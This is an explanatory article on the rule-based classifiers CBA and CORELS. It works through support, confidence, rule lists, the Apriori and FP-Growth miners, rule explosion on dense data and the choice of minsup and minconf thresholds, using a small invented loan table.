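# Rule-based classifiers CBA and CORELS: how they work and how the number of rules is kept under control

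## What are rule-based classifiers, and what do support and confidence measure?

A rule-based classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes using if-then rules. A case can be a loan applicant, a patient or a defendant, and the classes are the possible outcomes, such as "repaid" and "not repaid". A learning algorithm derives the rules from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. People can read the finished model and apply it by hand. CBA (Classification Based on Associations, 1998) and CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, 2017) are two algorithms that build such models.

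Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give an example that CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years, and the whole model has four lines:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes;
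- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

### Why courts and lenders want readable models

The Florida records come from a dispute about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica argued that its scores were racially biased. Nobody outside the company could tell why it gave a particular score or how large any bias was. Angelino and colleagues point out that courts using COMPAS had in effect assumed that no transparent model would be accurate enough. The researchers set out to test that assumption.

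One of those colleagues, Rudin (2018), argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should build interpretable models from the start. Designers commonly keep a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow) and explain it afterwards, which Rudin thought was likely to perpetuate bad practice. Bail is a typical use for interpretable models. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) built rule-based models to predict which defendants would commit a crime if released, reasoning that a decision maker who can read a model can also criticise and correct it.

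The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, requires a creditor who turns down an application to disclose the principal reasons. Stating that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders. But the notice may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant. European law goes further. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had refused after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a person is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision.

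Neither standard requires a lender to use if-then rules, but they make compliance easier because the rule that classified an applicant is itself a reason. However, if an applicant is refused under the model's last line, the only reason is that no earlier rule applied.

### Items, support and confidence

Ten invented loan cases are enough to work out every basic quantity by hand.

| Case | Income | Debt | Job | Repaid |
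|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | low | steady | yes |
| 2 | high | low | steady | yes |
| 3 | high | low | casual | yes |
| 4 | high | high | steady | yes |
| 5 | high | high | casual | no |
| 6 | low | low | steady | yes |
| 7 | low | low | casual | no |
| 8 | low | high | steady | no |
| 9 | low | high | casual | no |
| 10 | low | high | casual | no |

An *item* is one attribute with one value, such as "income = high". An *itemset* is a set of items that can all hold in one case, such as "income = high, debt = low". The pair "income = high, income = low" is not an itemset because no case can satisfy both. A rule's *antecedent* is its "if" part, an itemset that a case must satisfy. A *class association rule* has an antecedent and a class label as its "then" part. The term comes from *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Hsu and Ma, 1998), which introduced CBA.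 CBA and CORELS both work on categories, so a user must first cut a numeric attribute, such as income in dollars, into intervals. CBA accepts any number of classes, while Angelino and colleagues describe CORELS for two.

Three ratios describe a rule with antecedent X and class y. Let N be the number of cases, n(X) the number that satisfy X, and n(X, y) the number that satisfy X and belong to class y.

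| Quantity | Formula | "Income high, so repaid" | "Income high and debt low, so repaid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antecedent support | n(X) / N | 5/10 = 50% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Rule support | n(X, y) / N | 4/10 = 40% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Confidence | n(X, y) / n(X) | 4/5 = 80% | 3/3 = 100% |

Five applicants have a high income and four of them repaid, so the shorter rule has a confidence of 80%. With the extra item "debt = low", cases 4 and 5 no longer satisfy the antecedent. Case 5 was the only failure, so confidence rises to 100%, but the rule now covers three cases instead of five. An extra item can never raise support, because every case that satisfies the longer antecedent also satisfies the shorter one. Confidence, however, can rise or fall. If the extra item is "job = casual" instead, only cases 3 and 5 remain and confidence falls to 50%, the same as the repayment rate across the whole table.

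*Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) treats confidence as the strength of a rule and support as a matter of statistical significance. It adds that support also matters commercially, because a shop has little use for a pattern that rarely occurs. A user therefore normally sets two thresholds: *minsup*, the lowest acceptable support, and *minconf*, the lowest acceptable confidence. *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) uses these names, which are now standard. An itemset whose support reaches minsup is a *frequent itemset*. Changing the thresholds can reverse which of the two rules in the table is kept. Only the shorter rule meets a minsup of 40% and a minconf of 80%, while only the longer one meets a minsup of 30% and a minconf of 90%.

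CBA and CORELS define support differently. For each candidate rule in CBA, Liu and colleagues count the cases that satisfy the antecedent and the cases that also have the rule's class. They define support by the second count, which makes it rule support. In their example, three of ten cases satisfy the antecedent and two of those three have the class, so support is 20% and confidence is 66.7%. For CORELS, Angelino and colleagues define support as the share of cases that satisfy the antecedent, whatever their class, which is antecedent support. Thabtah's *A review of associative classification mining* avoids the confusion by calling the first count "actual occurrence" and the count that includes the class "support count".

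Whether a threshold applies to antecedent support or rule support affects which patterns pass it. Two of the ten applicants have a high income and a casual job, and one of them repaid. The antecedent has a support of 20%, but the rules predicting "yes" and "no" each have a rule support of 10%. A 20% threshold on antecedent support keeps the pattern, while the same threshold on rule support discards both rules. A minsup from a CBA experiment therefore cannot simply be reused in CORELS.

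### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

A set of rules becomes a classifier only when it also has a convention for cases that match several rules and for cases that match none.

A *rule list* settles both matters by order. The first rule that fits a case decides its class. The last line is the *default rule*, which has no condition and classifies every case that no earlier rule fits. One possible list for the ten applicants is this:

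- if debt is high and the job is casual, predict no;
- otherwise, if income is high, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

In CORELS, a rule *captures* a case when it is the first rule in the list that fits the case. The first rule captures cases 5, 9 and 10. The second captures only cases 1 to 4, because case 5, which also has a high income, has already been captured. The default rule applies to cases 6, 7 and 8 and misclassifies case 6, so the list makes one error in ten cases. The *prefix* is the ordered list of antecedents without the default rule. Angelino and colleagues also measure an antecedent's support in the context of a prefix, counting only the cases it captures. The support of "income = high" is 40% in this list, compared with 50% on its own.

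The order of the rules matters. If the first two rules swap places, "income = high" captures case 5 and wrongly predicts repayment, and the list makes two errors. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, suggested reading such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come near the top and the broad rules further down.

In an unordered *rule set*, each rule applies independently of the others. Lakkaraju and colleagues define the prediction as follows: a case that satisfies exactly one rule gets that rule's class, a case that satisfies none gets a default label, and a tie-breaking function decides when a case satisfies several. If the two rules above form a set instead of a list, case 5 satisfies both, and they predict different classes. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) calls this conflict negative overlap.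 If the rule with the higher confidence wins, the prediction is "no", because the rule about debt and casual work has a confidence of 100% and the income rule 80%. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead broke ties by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of a rule's confidence and its recall, where recall is the share of cases in the predicted class that satisfy the rule. Four of the five applicants who repaid satisfy the income rule, which scores 0.80. Three of the five who did not repay satisfy the rule about debt and casual work, which scores 0.75. The F1 score therefore selects the income rule, which wrongly predicts "yes" for case 5.

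So the rules of a set do not fully determine its predictions. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, either the default label or the tie-breaker was used 14% to 22% of the time. The advantage of a set is that each rule can be read on its own. In a list, "if income is high" in second place means "if income is high, and it is not the case that debt is high and the job casual", and rules further down have more of these hidden conditions.

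A *decision tree* tests one attribute at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class. Every path from the top to a leaf amounts to a rule. Siala and colleagues note that each case follows exactly one path, so a tree needs neither a default nor a tie-breaker. In the data on the ten applicants, an applicant repaid whenever at least two of three favourable conditions held: high income, low debt and a steady job. A tree that splits the applicants by income, then by debt, and then by job if the class is still undecided has six leaves and makes no errors. A rule list can express the same pattern with three rules of two items each, one for every pair of favourable conditions, and a default of "no".

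That saving is possible because a list can test several attributes in one step. Systopia's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a page by the research group that maintains CORELS, describes rule lists as "one-sided decision trees", in which one branch at each step ends in a class and only the other continues. Rivest proved that lists with at most k conditions per rule can represent everything that trees of depth k can, and more. Without a limit on size, any list can be rewritten as a tree and any tree as a list. Unordered rule sets have a similar advantage over trees of limited depth. According to *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a tree of depth L translates into a set of at most 2^(L−1) rules, but many rule sets of that size have no equivalent tree of the same depth.

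*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares decision trees and rule lists that classify the cases they can and pass the rest to a black box. Across 13 datasets, it found no evidence of a difference in accuracy when both kinds of model were carefully tuned and classified the same share of cases. This is a special setting, but the result gives some reason to choose between trees and lists by how easily people can read them.

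### From shopping baskets to CORELS

These algorithms draw on two lines of research. One is the theory of learning, in which Rivest, at MIT, introduced decision lists (another name for rule lists) to represent yes-or-no functions. The main result was that a computer can learn such lists efficiently from examples, for any fixed limit on the number of conditions per rule.

The other line of research began in retail. Bar-code scanners had given shops large files of customer purchases, and in 1993 Agrawal and colleagues at IBM looked for a way to extract rules from them. One of their examples was that 90% of the purchases that include bread and butter also include milk. Such data has no class label, so any item could appear in the "then" part. A year later Agrawal and Srikant published Apriori, a much faster algorithm for finding the frequent itemsets the rules depend on. Later algorithms, such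 as FP-Growth, find the same itemsets using different methods.

Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas in CBA. They adapted Apriori so that only a class label could appear in the "then" part, and they arranged the chosen rules in an ordered list with a default class. They objected that existing learners such as C4.5, a popular decision-tree program, aim for a small set of rules and miss others that people would find useful. In one drug-screening project, biologists wanted rules that related a sample's colour to its final outcome. CBA found such rules in the data, while C4.5 found none.

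After mining every rule, CBA has to choose which ones to use. With m rules there are 2^m possible subsets, even ignoring their order, and Liu and colleagues report that m can exceed 10,000. They judged an exhaustive search infeasible, so CBA selects rules greedily, starting with those of highest confidence. The resulting list may be good, but there is no way to tell from this procedure how much better another list might be.

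CORELS, which researchers at Berkeley, Harvard and Duke first presented in 2017, looks for the rule list with the lowest score, where the score is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. Once it has examined or ruled out every possible list, it returns the best one with a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other list scores lower. The proof covers only lists built from the antecedents that the user supplies. Angelino and colleagues obtain these by mining frequent itemsets beforehand, so CORELS, like CBA, depends on a miner that returns a manageable number of patterns.

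## Why can FP-Growth return more rules than anyone can use?

FP-Growth is one of the most popular frequent-itemset miners. Like Apriori, it returns every itemset that reaches minsup, but usually with much less computation. On many tables the complete list contains millions of itemsets, and using a faster miner does not shorten it.

### Apriori

The simplest miner would count every possible itemset in the data. Apriori avoids most of this counting because adding an item to an itemset can never raise its support. If too few people have a high income, every longer itemset that includes "income = high" is also too rare, so Apriori can skip them all.

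Agrawal and Srikant designed Apriori to read the data once for each length of itemset. The first pass counts single items. Before each later pass, the algorithm draws up a list of candidates, which are the itemsets that could still turn out to be frequent. It does so in two steps:

- join: combine any two frequent itemsets from the previous pass that differ only in their last item, with all items in a fixed order;
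- prune: delete any combination that has a subset the previous pass did not find frequent.

It then reads the whole table, counts the candidates and keeps those that reach minsup. When no candidates are left, it stops.

Suppose we run Apriori on the ten loan cases, without the class column and with a minsup of 20%, which means a minimum count of 2. Each of the six items occurs five times, so all six are frequent. The join step combines them into 15 pairs. Three of these contain two values of one attribute, such as high and low income, and never occur. The other 12 occur two or three times each, so they are frequent. The join step combines these into 14 triples, and the prune step deletes the six that contain two values of one attribute. Of the remaining eight, only two occur twice: "income = high, debt = low, job = steady" and "income = low, debt = high, job = casual". They share no items,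 so the join step can't produce a candidate with four items. In total, Apriori counts the occurrences of 29 itemsets and finds that 20 are frequent.

Apriori's candidates become a burden with larger data. Han, Pei and Yin (2000), in *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation*, note that 10,000 frequent items lead to more than 10 million candidate pairs. Apriori also rereads the table for every extra item in the longest pattern. If the candidates do not fit in memory, Agrawal and Srikant's program generates as many as will fit, reads the table, and repeats with the next batch. If the frequent itemsets from the previous pass do not fit either, the program can no longer prune candidates.

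### FP-Growth

Han and colleagues proposed FP-Growth to avoid generating candidates. It reads the table only twice. The first scan counts the items, drops the infrequent ones and sorts the rest from most to least common. The second scan copies each case into a prefix tree called an FP-tree (frequent-pattern tree). Cases that start with the same items share a path from the root, and each node records how many cases pass through it. An index links all the nodes that hold the same item.

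In the loan data every item occurs five times, so the sorting ends in a tie and the order of the columns can serve instead. Case 1 creates a path from "income = high" to "debt = low" to "job = steady". Case 2 is identical and raises the three counts to 2. Case 3 shares the first two nodes and then branches off to "job = casual". After ten cases, the tree stores 30 values in 14 nodes:

| Income | Debt | Job |
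|---|---|---|
| high: 5 | low: 3 | steady: 2; casual: 1 |
| | high: 2 | steady: 1; casual: 1 |
| low: 5 | low: 2 | steady: 1; casual: 1 |
| | high: 3 | steady: 1; casual: 2 |

FP-Growth then works through the items one at a time, starting with those at the bottom of the tree. For "job = casual", it follows the index to the four nodes that hold this item and reads the path above each one. Each path takes the count of the "casual" node beneath it:

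- income = high, debt = low: 1;
- income = high, debt = high: 1;
- income = low, debt = low: 1;
- income = low, debt = high: 2.

These paths are the *conditional pattern base* of "job = casual", in effect a small table of the five casual workers. High income occurs twice in it, low income three times, low debt twice and high debt three times. All four items reach the minimum count of 2, so each forms a frequent pair with "job = casual".

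The algorithm builds a smaller FP-tree from this base and repeats the procedure on it. Of the three casual workers with high debt, one has a high income and two have a low income. Only low income reaches the minimum count, which yields the triple "income = low, debt = high, job = casual" (cases 9 and 10). The two casual workers with low debt have different incomes, so they yield no triple. The branch for "job = casual" therefore contains six frequent itemsets: the item itself, four pairs and one triple. The branch for "job = steady" also contains six, each debt item adds three, and each income item adds one. The total is 20, the same as with Apriori.

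If a tree is a single path, FP-Growth skips the recursion and lists every combination of the items on it. Each combination's count is the lowest count among its items.

On synthetic data, Han and colleagues found that FP-Growth was about ten times as fast as Apriori, and the gap widened as they lowered the minimum support threshold (minsup). The FP-tree can also be far smaller than the data. In Connect-4, a table of 67,557 positions from the board game, the frequent items at a minsup of 50% occur 2,219,609 times, but the tree has only 13,449 nodes. Those nodes encode hundreds of thousands of frequent itemsets.

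The FP-tree compresses the input but does not shorten the output. Han and colleagues give the example of a frequent pattern with 100 items. The FP-tree stores it as one path of 100 nodes, but the algorithm must still generate about 10^30 itemsets from it.

FP-Growth can also mine class association rules. Two of its designers used it this way a year later in CMAR (Li, Han and Pei, 2001), a classifier that combines several rules for each prediction. CMAR records the classes of the cases in the tree, so the rules for an itemset are available as soon as the algorithm finds it. In the loan data, for example, neither of the two applicants with a low income, high debt and a casual job repaid, which gives a rule for "no" with a confidence of 100%. But Li and colleagues described the "huge set of mined rules" as a problem for this kind of classifier, because a program has to store, retrieve, prune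 and sort them all.

### How many itemsets and rules are possible

*Rule explosion* is growth in the number of mined rules beyond what anyone can store, search or read. It happens because every subset of a frequent itemset is also frequent, which is the same property that makes Apriori efficient. An itemset with k items has 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets, counting itself. A frequent itemset of three items therefore yields seven frequent itemsets, one of ten items yields 1,023, and one of 20 items yields more than a million.

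General association rules, which allow any item in the "then" part, are even more numerous. Each of d items can go in the "if" part, the "then" part or neither, which gives 3^d arrangements. A rule needs both parts, so the 2^d arrangements with an empty "if" part and the 2^d with an empty "then" part don't count. The arrangement with both parts empty is in both groups, so one has to be added back after subtracting them. This leaves 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1 possible rules, or 57,002 for ten items. Ten items and two classes allow only 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 class association rules, but that number still roughly doubles with every extra item.

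In a table with l attributes of v values each, an itemset either includes one of an attribute's v values or leaves the attribute out. This gives v + 1 choices per attribute and (v + 1)^l − 1 non-empty itemsets. The loan table has 3^3 − 1 = 26 itemsets, and a table with 20 two-valued attributes has about 3.5 billion. Only 800 of those 3.5 billion have one or two items, while about 635 million have exactly 13.

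Minsup determines how many of the possible itemsets reach the list. In the loan table the numbers are small:

| Minsup | Minimum count | Frequent itemsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 26 |
| 20% | 2 | 20 |
| 30% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |

At a minsup of 10%, a combination needs to occur in only one case to count as frequent, so every combination in the data is frequent. A high minsup also removes useful rules, so how to choose the threshold is a separate question.

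### Why classification tables are worse than shopping baskets

The early miners were made for shopping baskets. A supermarket stocks thousands of products, and a customer buys a few of them. In a classification table, by contrast, every row has a value for every attribute. Goethals and Zaki (2003), in *FIMI'03*, a report on a contest between miners, list the sizes of several standard datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Different items | Average items per row |
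|---|---|---|---|
| retail (supermarket baskets) | 88,162 | 16,469 | 10.3 |
| mushroom | 8,124 | 119 | 23 |
| chess (endgame positions) | 3,196 | 75 | 37 |
| connect (Connect-4) | 67,557 | 129 | 43 |
| pumsb (census records) | 49,046 | 2,113 | 74 |

An average supermarket basket contains less than 0.1% of the products on sale, while a row describing a chess position contains about half of all the items in its table. A row with 37 items contains 2^37 − 1 non-empty itemsets, or about 137 billion.

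*Brute-Force Mining of High-Confidence Classification Rules* (Bayardo, 1997) explains why Apriori works better on market baskets than on classification tables. Baskets are irregular, so few long itemsets are frequent and the algorithm soon runs out of candidates. In a classification table, even large itemsets are likely to reach minsup. Pruning often had little effect until several passes into the run, and by then there were too many candidates to manage.

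Correlation between attributes further increases the number of frequent itemsets. A large table might have 20 attributes, each dividing the rows evenly between two values, and a minsup of 30%. If the attributes are independent, two values from different attributes occur together in about 25% of the rows, so only the 40 single items are frequent. If the attributes are perfectly correlated, there are only two kinds of row. Every combination of values from one kind then has a support of 50%, so 2,097,150 itemsets are frequent. Real tables lie between these extremes, but the attributes of a classification table are often correlated because they describe the same object, as the features of a chess position do.

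Very common values have a similar effect even without correlation. If each of the 20 attributes has one value that holds in 90% of the rows, any combination of up to 11 of these values has a support above 30%. That gives 784,625 frequent itemsets. The census data contain many such values. A second version of the file, pumsb*, leaves out the 25 most common items, which shortens the average row from 74 items to 50.5. The removed items therefore occur in 94% of the rows on average, and almost any small group of them will be frequent.

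Data miners call tables like these *dense*. The term has no agreed formal definition, but it usually means that a table produces many long frequent itemsets even when minsup is high.

### Measurements on real data

Bayardo ran plain Apriori on nine classification datasets with a minimum support of 1% or 20 rows, whichever was larger. On four of them (Chess, Connect-4, DNA and Vote), the candidates exceeded the 64 MB of memory and Bayardo had to stop the run. Vote, which holds the voting records of members of the US Congress, has only 435 rows and 17 attributes, including the class.

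Bayardo then added pruning methods that exploit the structure of classification data, such as never combining two values of the same attribute. These methods were enough for Vote, which took between 4 and 22 seconds. For the other three datasets, the program still reached its limit of 30,000 candidates and had to merge values or drop attributes, at the risk of losing rules. It did so 33 times for Chess and nearly 200 times for DNA. Memory has grown enormously since 1997, so the limit is out of date, but the number of itemsets in these tables has not changed.

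Shopping data can also produce a huge number of rules if the minimum support threshold is low enough. In 2001, Zheng, Kohavi and Mason compared five mining algorithms, mostly on real retail and web-shop data. Goethals and Zaki recall that several were slower than their inventors had claimed. On one dataset, lowering the minimum support by 0.02% raised the number of rules from under a million to over a billion. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the choice of algorithm mattered only at thresholds that produced more rules than anyone could use.

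The contest that Goethals and Zaki organised in 2003 gave a similar result for itemsets. They tested 18 programs that list all frequent itemsets, using 14 datasets and allowing ten minutes per run. Some programs crashed on dense data, and one of these failed on the chess, mushroom and pumsb datasets at low thresholds. Goethals and Zaki could not test any program at the lowest thresholds, because the output file would have exceeded their system's 2 GB limit. At 50 bytes per itemset, a 2 GB file holds about 40 million itemsets.

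Chess shows how quickly the number rises. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2008), in *Integration of Classification and Pattern Mining*, mined patterns from its 3,196 rows to use as inputs for other classifiers:

| Minimum count | Share of rows | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 94% | 136 |
| 2,800 | 88% | 1,031 |
| 2,500 | 78% | 6,837 |
| 2,200 | 69% | 28,358 |
| 2,000 | 63% | 68,967 |

The last line still has 68,967 patterns, even though each must hold in nearly two thirds of all positions. Cheng and colleagues give no figure for a minimum count of 1. The extra patterns were of little use for prediction, since a decision tree was right 97.1% of the time with 136 patterns and 97.6% with all 68,967.

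Karabulut, Groth and Degeler (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data*, measured the lists that miners pass to CBA and CORELS. They ran FP-Growth on five public datasets with a minsup of 1%. CORELS received 2,047 itemsets for the 286 rows of Breast Cancer, 23,271 for Mushroom, 37,104 for Chess, and 275,003 for Spambase, a table of 4,601 emails with 57 attributes.

These numbers are high even though the experiment allowed at most two conditions per rule. (For CORELS, the limit must have allowed itemsets of three items, since the 43 items of Breast Cancer form only 946 singles and pairs.) When the researchers allowed three or four conditions, at a minsup of 5%, Chess and Spambase produced millions of rules and the miners ran for hours.

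In a follow-up, Karabulut, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, again allowed at most two conditions. They averaged the number of patterns that FP-Growth supplied to CBA and CORELS, for five small medical tables of about 100 rows and five larger tables of 300 to 8,000 rows:

| Minsup | Small tables | Larger tables |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 266 | 13,454 |
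| 20% | 422 | 14,882 |
| 10% | 934 | 19,588 |
| 5% | 2,066 | 44,424 |
| 1% | 13,991 | 59,603 |

In a table of 100 patients, a minsup of 1% means that a pattern is listed even if it occurs in only one patient. The list then has about 140 patterns per patient, and many of them probably describe only one person's record. On the larger tables, lowering minsup from 20% to 1% quadrupled the number of patterns, while the average accuracy of the classifiers stayed at about 88%.

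### Can a program predict the length of the list?

If users knew before mining how many frequent itemsets each threshold would give, they could pick one that gives, say, 5,000. In general, there is no known shortcut for counting the itemsets. *Reductions for Frequency-Based Data Mining Problems* (2017) cites a proof that counting them is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It also cites a similar proof by Yang for *maximal* frequent itemsets, which are those not contained in any longer frequent itemset.

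Estimating the number of frequent itemsets can be as hard as counting them exactly. According to *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020), Boley and Grosskreutz built on work by Khot to show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation. For the same reason, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a nearly uniform random sample of the itemsets, which would otherwise be an obvious way to get a sense of a list too long to print. Both results depend on an unproved assumption about how long certain hard problems take to solve.

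Looking only for rules about one outcome doesn't solve the problem either. *Computational Complexity of Three Central Problems in Itemset Mining* (2020) proves that mining confident rules with a given item in the "then" part is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every table. *Space Lower Bounds for Itemset Frequency Sketches* (2014) shows that finding even one frequent itemset of nearly the greatest possible length is NP-hard.

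These results describe the worst case, and ordinary data can be easier. *Consistent Subset Sampling* (2014) reports that a method Boley and Grosskreutz also proposed, which has no guarantees, estimated the number of patterns efficiently in experiments on dense data. Without such a tool, a user has to start with a high minsup and lower it step by step. The Chess figures suggest small steps, since lowering minsup from 94% to 88% of the rows multiplied the number of patterns by more than seven.

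### Time, memory and reading

A long list costs computing time, memory and human attention, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing for the others.

A miner's running time depends partly on its method and partly on the length of its output. FP-Growth improves the method, but as *Consistent Subset Sampling* notes, no algorithm can list the frequent itemsets faster than it can write them down. At a million itemsets per second, listing the 3.5 billion possible with 20 two-valued attributes would take about an hour. Listing the itemsets in a single row of the chess dataset would take 38 hours, and listing those in a row of the connect dataset would take more than three months.

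Building a classifier from the list also takes time. In the 2025 experiments of Karabulut and colleagues, mining Spambase and building a CORELS model took 1,258 seconds with the 275,003 itemsets from FP-Growth. With 1,409 itemsets from a neural network trained to find associations, it took about 5 seconds, and the model was slightly more accurate (87.3% against 85.4%). One reason for the difference is that the order of rules in a list matters, so the number of possible lists grows much faster than the number of antecedents. The 37,104 antecedents for the Chess dataset can form about 51 trillion different sequences of three.

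Memory is a separate constraint because a miner can run out of it before producing anything. Apriori has to hold its candidates in memory, which for a single pattern of 100 items can take up to 5 × 10^30 units, according to *H-mine* (Pei and colleagues, 2007). The paper adds that the memory use of miners is hard to predict. FP-Growth is much safer because its main tree, excluding the root, never has more nodes than the total number of times the frequent items occur in the data. Han and colleagues still warn that the tree of a very large database may not fit in memory, and they suggest splitting the database or keeping the tree on disk.

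The output also takes up space. A miner can write each itemset to disk and remove it from memory, but CBA has to compare its rules with one another, and its designers set a limit of 80,000 candidate rules in memory. Some miners save space by returning only *closed* itemsets, which are those that match fewer cases if any item is added. A program can compute the support of every other frequent itemset from these.

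Human attention is the scarcest of the three, and faster hardware does not add to it. At ten seconds per rule, reading 1,000 rules takes almost three hours. The 59,603 patterns in the 2026 experiments would take 166 hours, or about four working weeks, and a million rules would take well over a year of full-time work. Many of the rules would also be near-duplicates, since a frequent itemset of ten items has 1,022 smaller non-empty subsets that are also frequent.

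## What do minimum support and minimum confidence keep out?

Raising minsup or minconf is the usual way to shorten a list of rules. The two thresholds act at different stages and discard different rules, so neither can replace the other. CBA uses both. CORELS mines antecedents with no class attached, so it uses only minsup at that stage. Its penalty λ later acts as another support threshold.

### How the two thresholds act

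A miner can apply minsup during the search, as Apriori does when it skips every itemset that contains an infrequent one. It can't use minconf in the same way, because adding a condition to a rule can raise or lower its confidence. For "income high, so repaid", adding "debt = low" raises confidence from 80% to 100%, while adding "debt = high" lowers it to 50%. A miner that dropped a rule for low confidence could miss a longer rule with higher confidence. Most programs therefore find the frequent itemsets first and apply minconf afterwards. As a result, raising minsup saves more computing time and memory than raising minconf, which mainly shortens the output.

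The ten loan cases yield these numbers of class association rules:

| Minimum rule support | Minconf 60% | Minconf 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 14 |
| 20% | 14 | 8 |
| 30% | 12 | 6 |
| 40% | 6 | 0 |

Raising minsup from 30% to 40% removes six rules with a confidence of 100%, such as "income high and debt low, so repaid". The six rules that remain have one condition each and a confidence of 80%. At a minsup of 10%, six of the 20 rules each describe a single applicant.

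Some methods use confidence to guide the search. The 80% for high income is a weighted average of the 100% for three applicants with low debt and the 50% for two with high debt. An average cannot exceed all of its parts, so whichever attribute we add, at least one of its values gives a rule that is at least as confident. Thabtah describes ADT, a method that Wang and colleagues built on this property in 2000. ADT has no minsup. It starts with the longest rules and considers a shorter one only if, for every attribute left out, some value gives a confident longer rule. Across 21 datasets, ADT was on average 1.7 percentage points more accurate than CBA, but the number of confident candidates can be huge.

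Coenen, Leng and Zhang (2005), in *Threshold Tuning for Improved Classification Association Rule Mining*, took the opposite approach with an algorithm called TFPC. Once TFPC finds a rule that meets both thresholds, it stops looking for longer rules that contain the same conditions and predict the same class. With a minsup of 1% and a minconf of 50%, it kept an average of 298 rules on 18 datasets, compared with 15,361 from a complete search. But it can stop too early. In the loan table, it would accept "income = high" at 80% confidence and never reach the longer rule that adds low debt and has 100% confidence. In *Obtaining Best Parameter Values for Accurate Classification*, Coenen and Leng found that TFPC classified 67.1% of tic-tac-toe positions correctly with the 1% and 50% thresholds, and 96.5% with a minsup of 1.5% and a minconf of 74.2%.

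### Why the number of rules can jump

If many itemsets have almost the same support, a small reduction in minsup can let them all in. Suppose again that a table has 20 independent attributes, each with one value that holds in 90% of the rows. Any nine of these values occur together in 38.7% of the rows, and any ten in 34.9%. Lowering minsup from 38% to 35% therefore adds no itemsets, but lowering it from 35% to 34% adds all 184,756 combinations of ten values.

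Real attributes are less regular, but strongly correlated values have a similar effect, because all their combinations have nearly the same support. In *Tuning Hyperparameters of Classification Based on Associations (CBA)*, Kliegr and Kuchař (2019) rejected the standard tuning methods, which try settings at random or on a grid, because a small change in a threshold can cause such a steep increase.

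### What happens when minsup is too high or too low

A high minsup excludes rules that match few cases, even if they are always right. Liu and colleagues add that the remaining rules may not cover all the training cases, which makes CBA less accurate. Small classes are affected most, because a rule's support cannot exceed the share of cases in its class. If 3% of card payments are fraudulent and minsup is 5%, no rule for fraud can meet the threshold.

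In a small dataset, a low minimum support lets in rules based on very few cases. In the tables of about 100 patients, 1% was one person, while in Adult, a census dataset, it is 488 people.

Coenen and Leng tested the effect on 25 datasets. They ran CBA with a minsup of 1% and a minconf of 50%, the values researchers usually choose, and then searched for a better pair. These six datasets show the range of results:

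| Dataset | Cases | Classes | Accuracy at 1% and 50% | Best accuracy found | Minsup and minconf for the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo (animals) | 101 | 7 | 40.4% | 93.1% | 7.4% and 50.0% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 351 | 2 | 31.6% | 89.5% | 10.0% and 49.2% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 2 | 75.0% | 75.7% | 2.8% and 50.0% |
| Letter recognition | 20,000 | 26 | 28.6% | 58.9% | 0.1% and 13.7% |
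| Chess endgames with 18 classes | 28,056 | 18 | 0.0% | 39.8% | 0.1% and 24.0% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 2 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 0.1% and 48.4% |

CBA improved on 20 of the 25 datasets. Its average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 79.6%, but the median gain was only 1.9 points, so a few very bad results account for most of the difference. Small tables tended to need a higher minsup, while tables with more than 5,000 cases usually did better with a minsup below 1%. A minconf of 50% was too high for some tables with many classes, and no rule in the chess table reached it. CMAR, which combines several rules for each prediction, was less sensitive and gained 3.1 points on average.

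These gains are probably overstated, because Coenen and Leng chose the best thresholds by their accuracy on the same test data they used to report the results. Some of CBA's low scores also look wrong. An accuracy of 31.6% with two classes is worse than random guessing, and with the same thresholds Liu and colleagues' original program reached about 92% on Ionosphere and 95% on Zoo. Coenen and Leng wrote their own version of CBA and used different software to divide numeric values into intervals, which may explain part of the gap.

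### Base rates and lift

Confidence means little without the *base rate*, the share of all cases that belong to the rule's class. If 95% of cases are "no", a rule that predicts "no" with 95% confidence is no better than always predicting "no".

*Lift* corrects for this by dividing a rule's confidence by the base rate of its class. *Associative Classification in R* (Hahsler, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) gives the equivalent formula as rule support divided by the product of the antecedent's support and the class's support. A lift of 1 means the conditions make no difference, and a lift above 1 means the class is more common among cases that satisfy the conditions than among all cases. In the loan table, "income high, so repaid" has a confidence of 80% and half of all applicants repaid, so its lift is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

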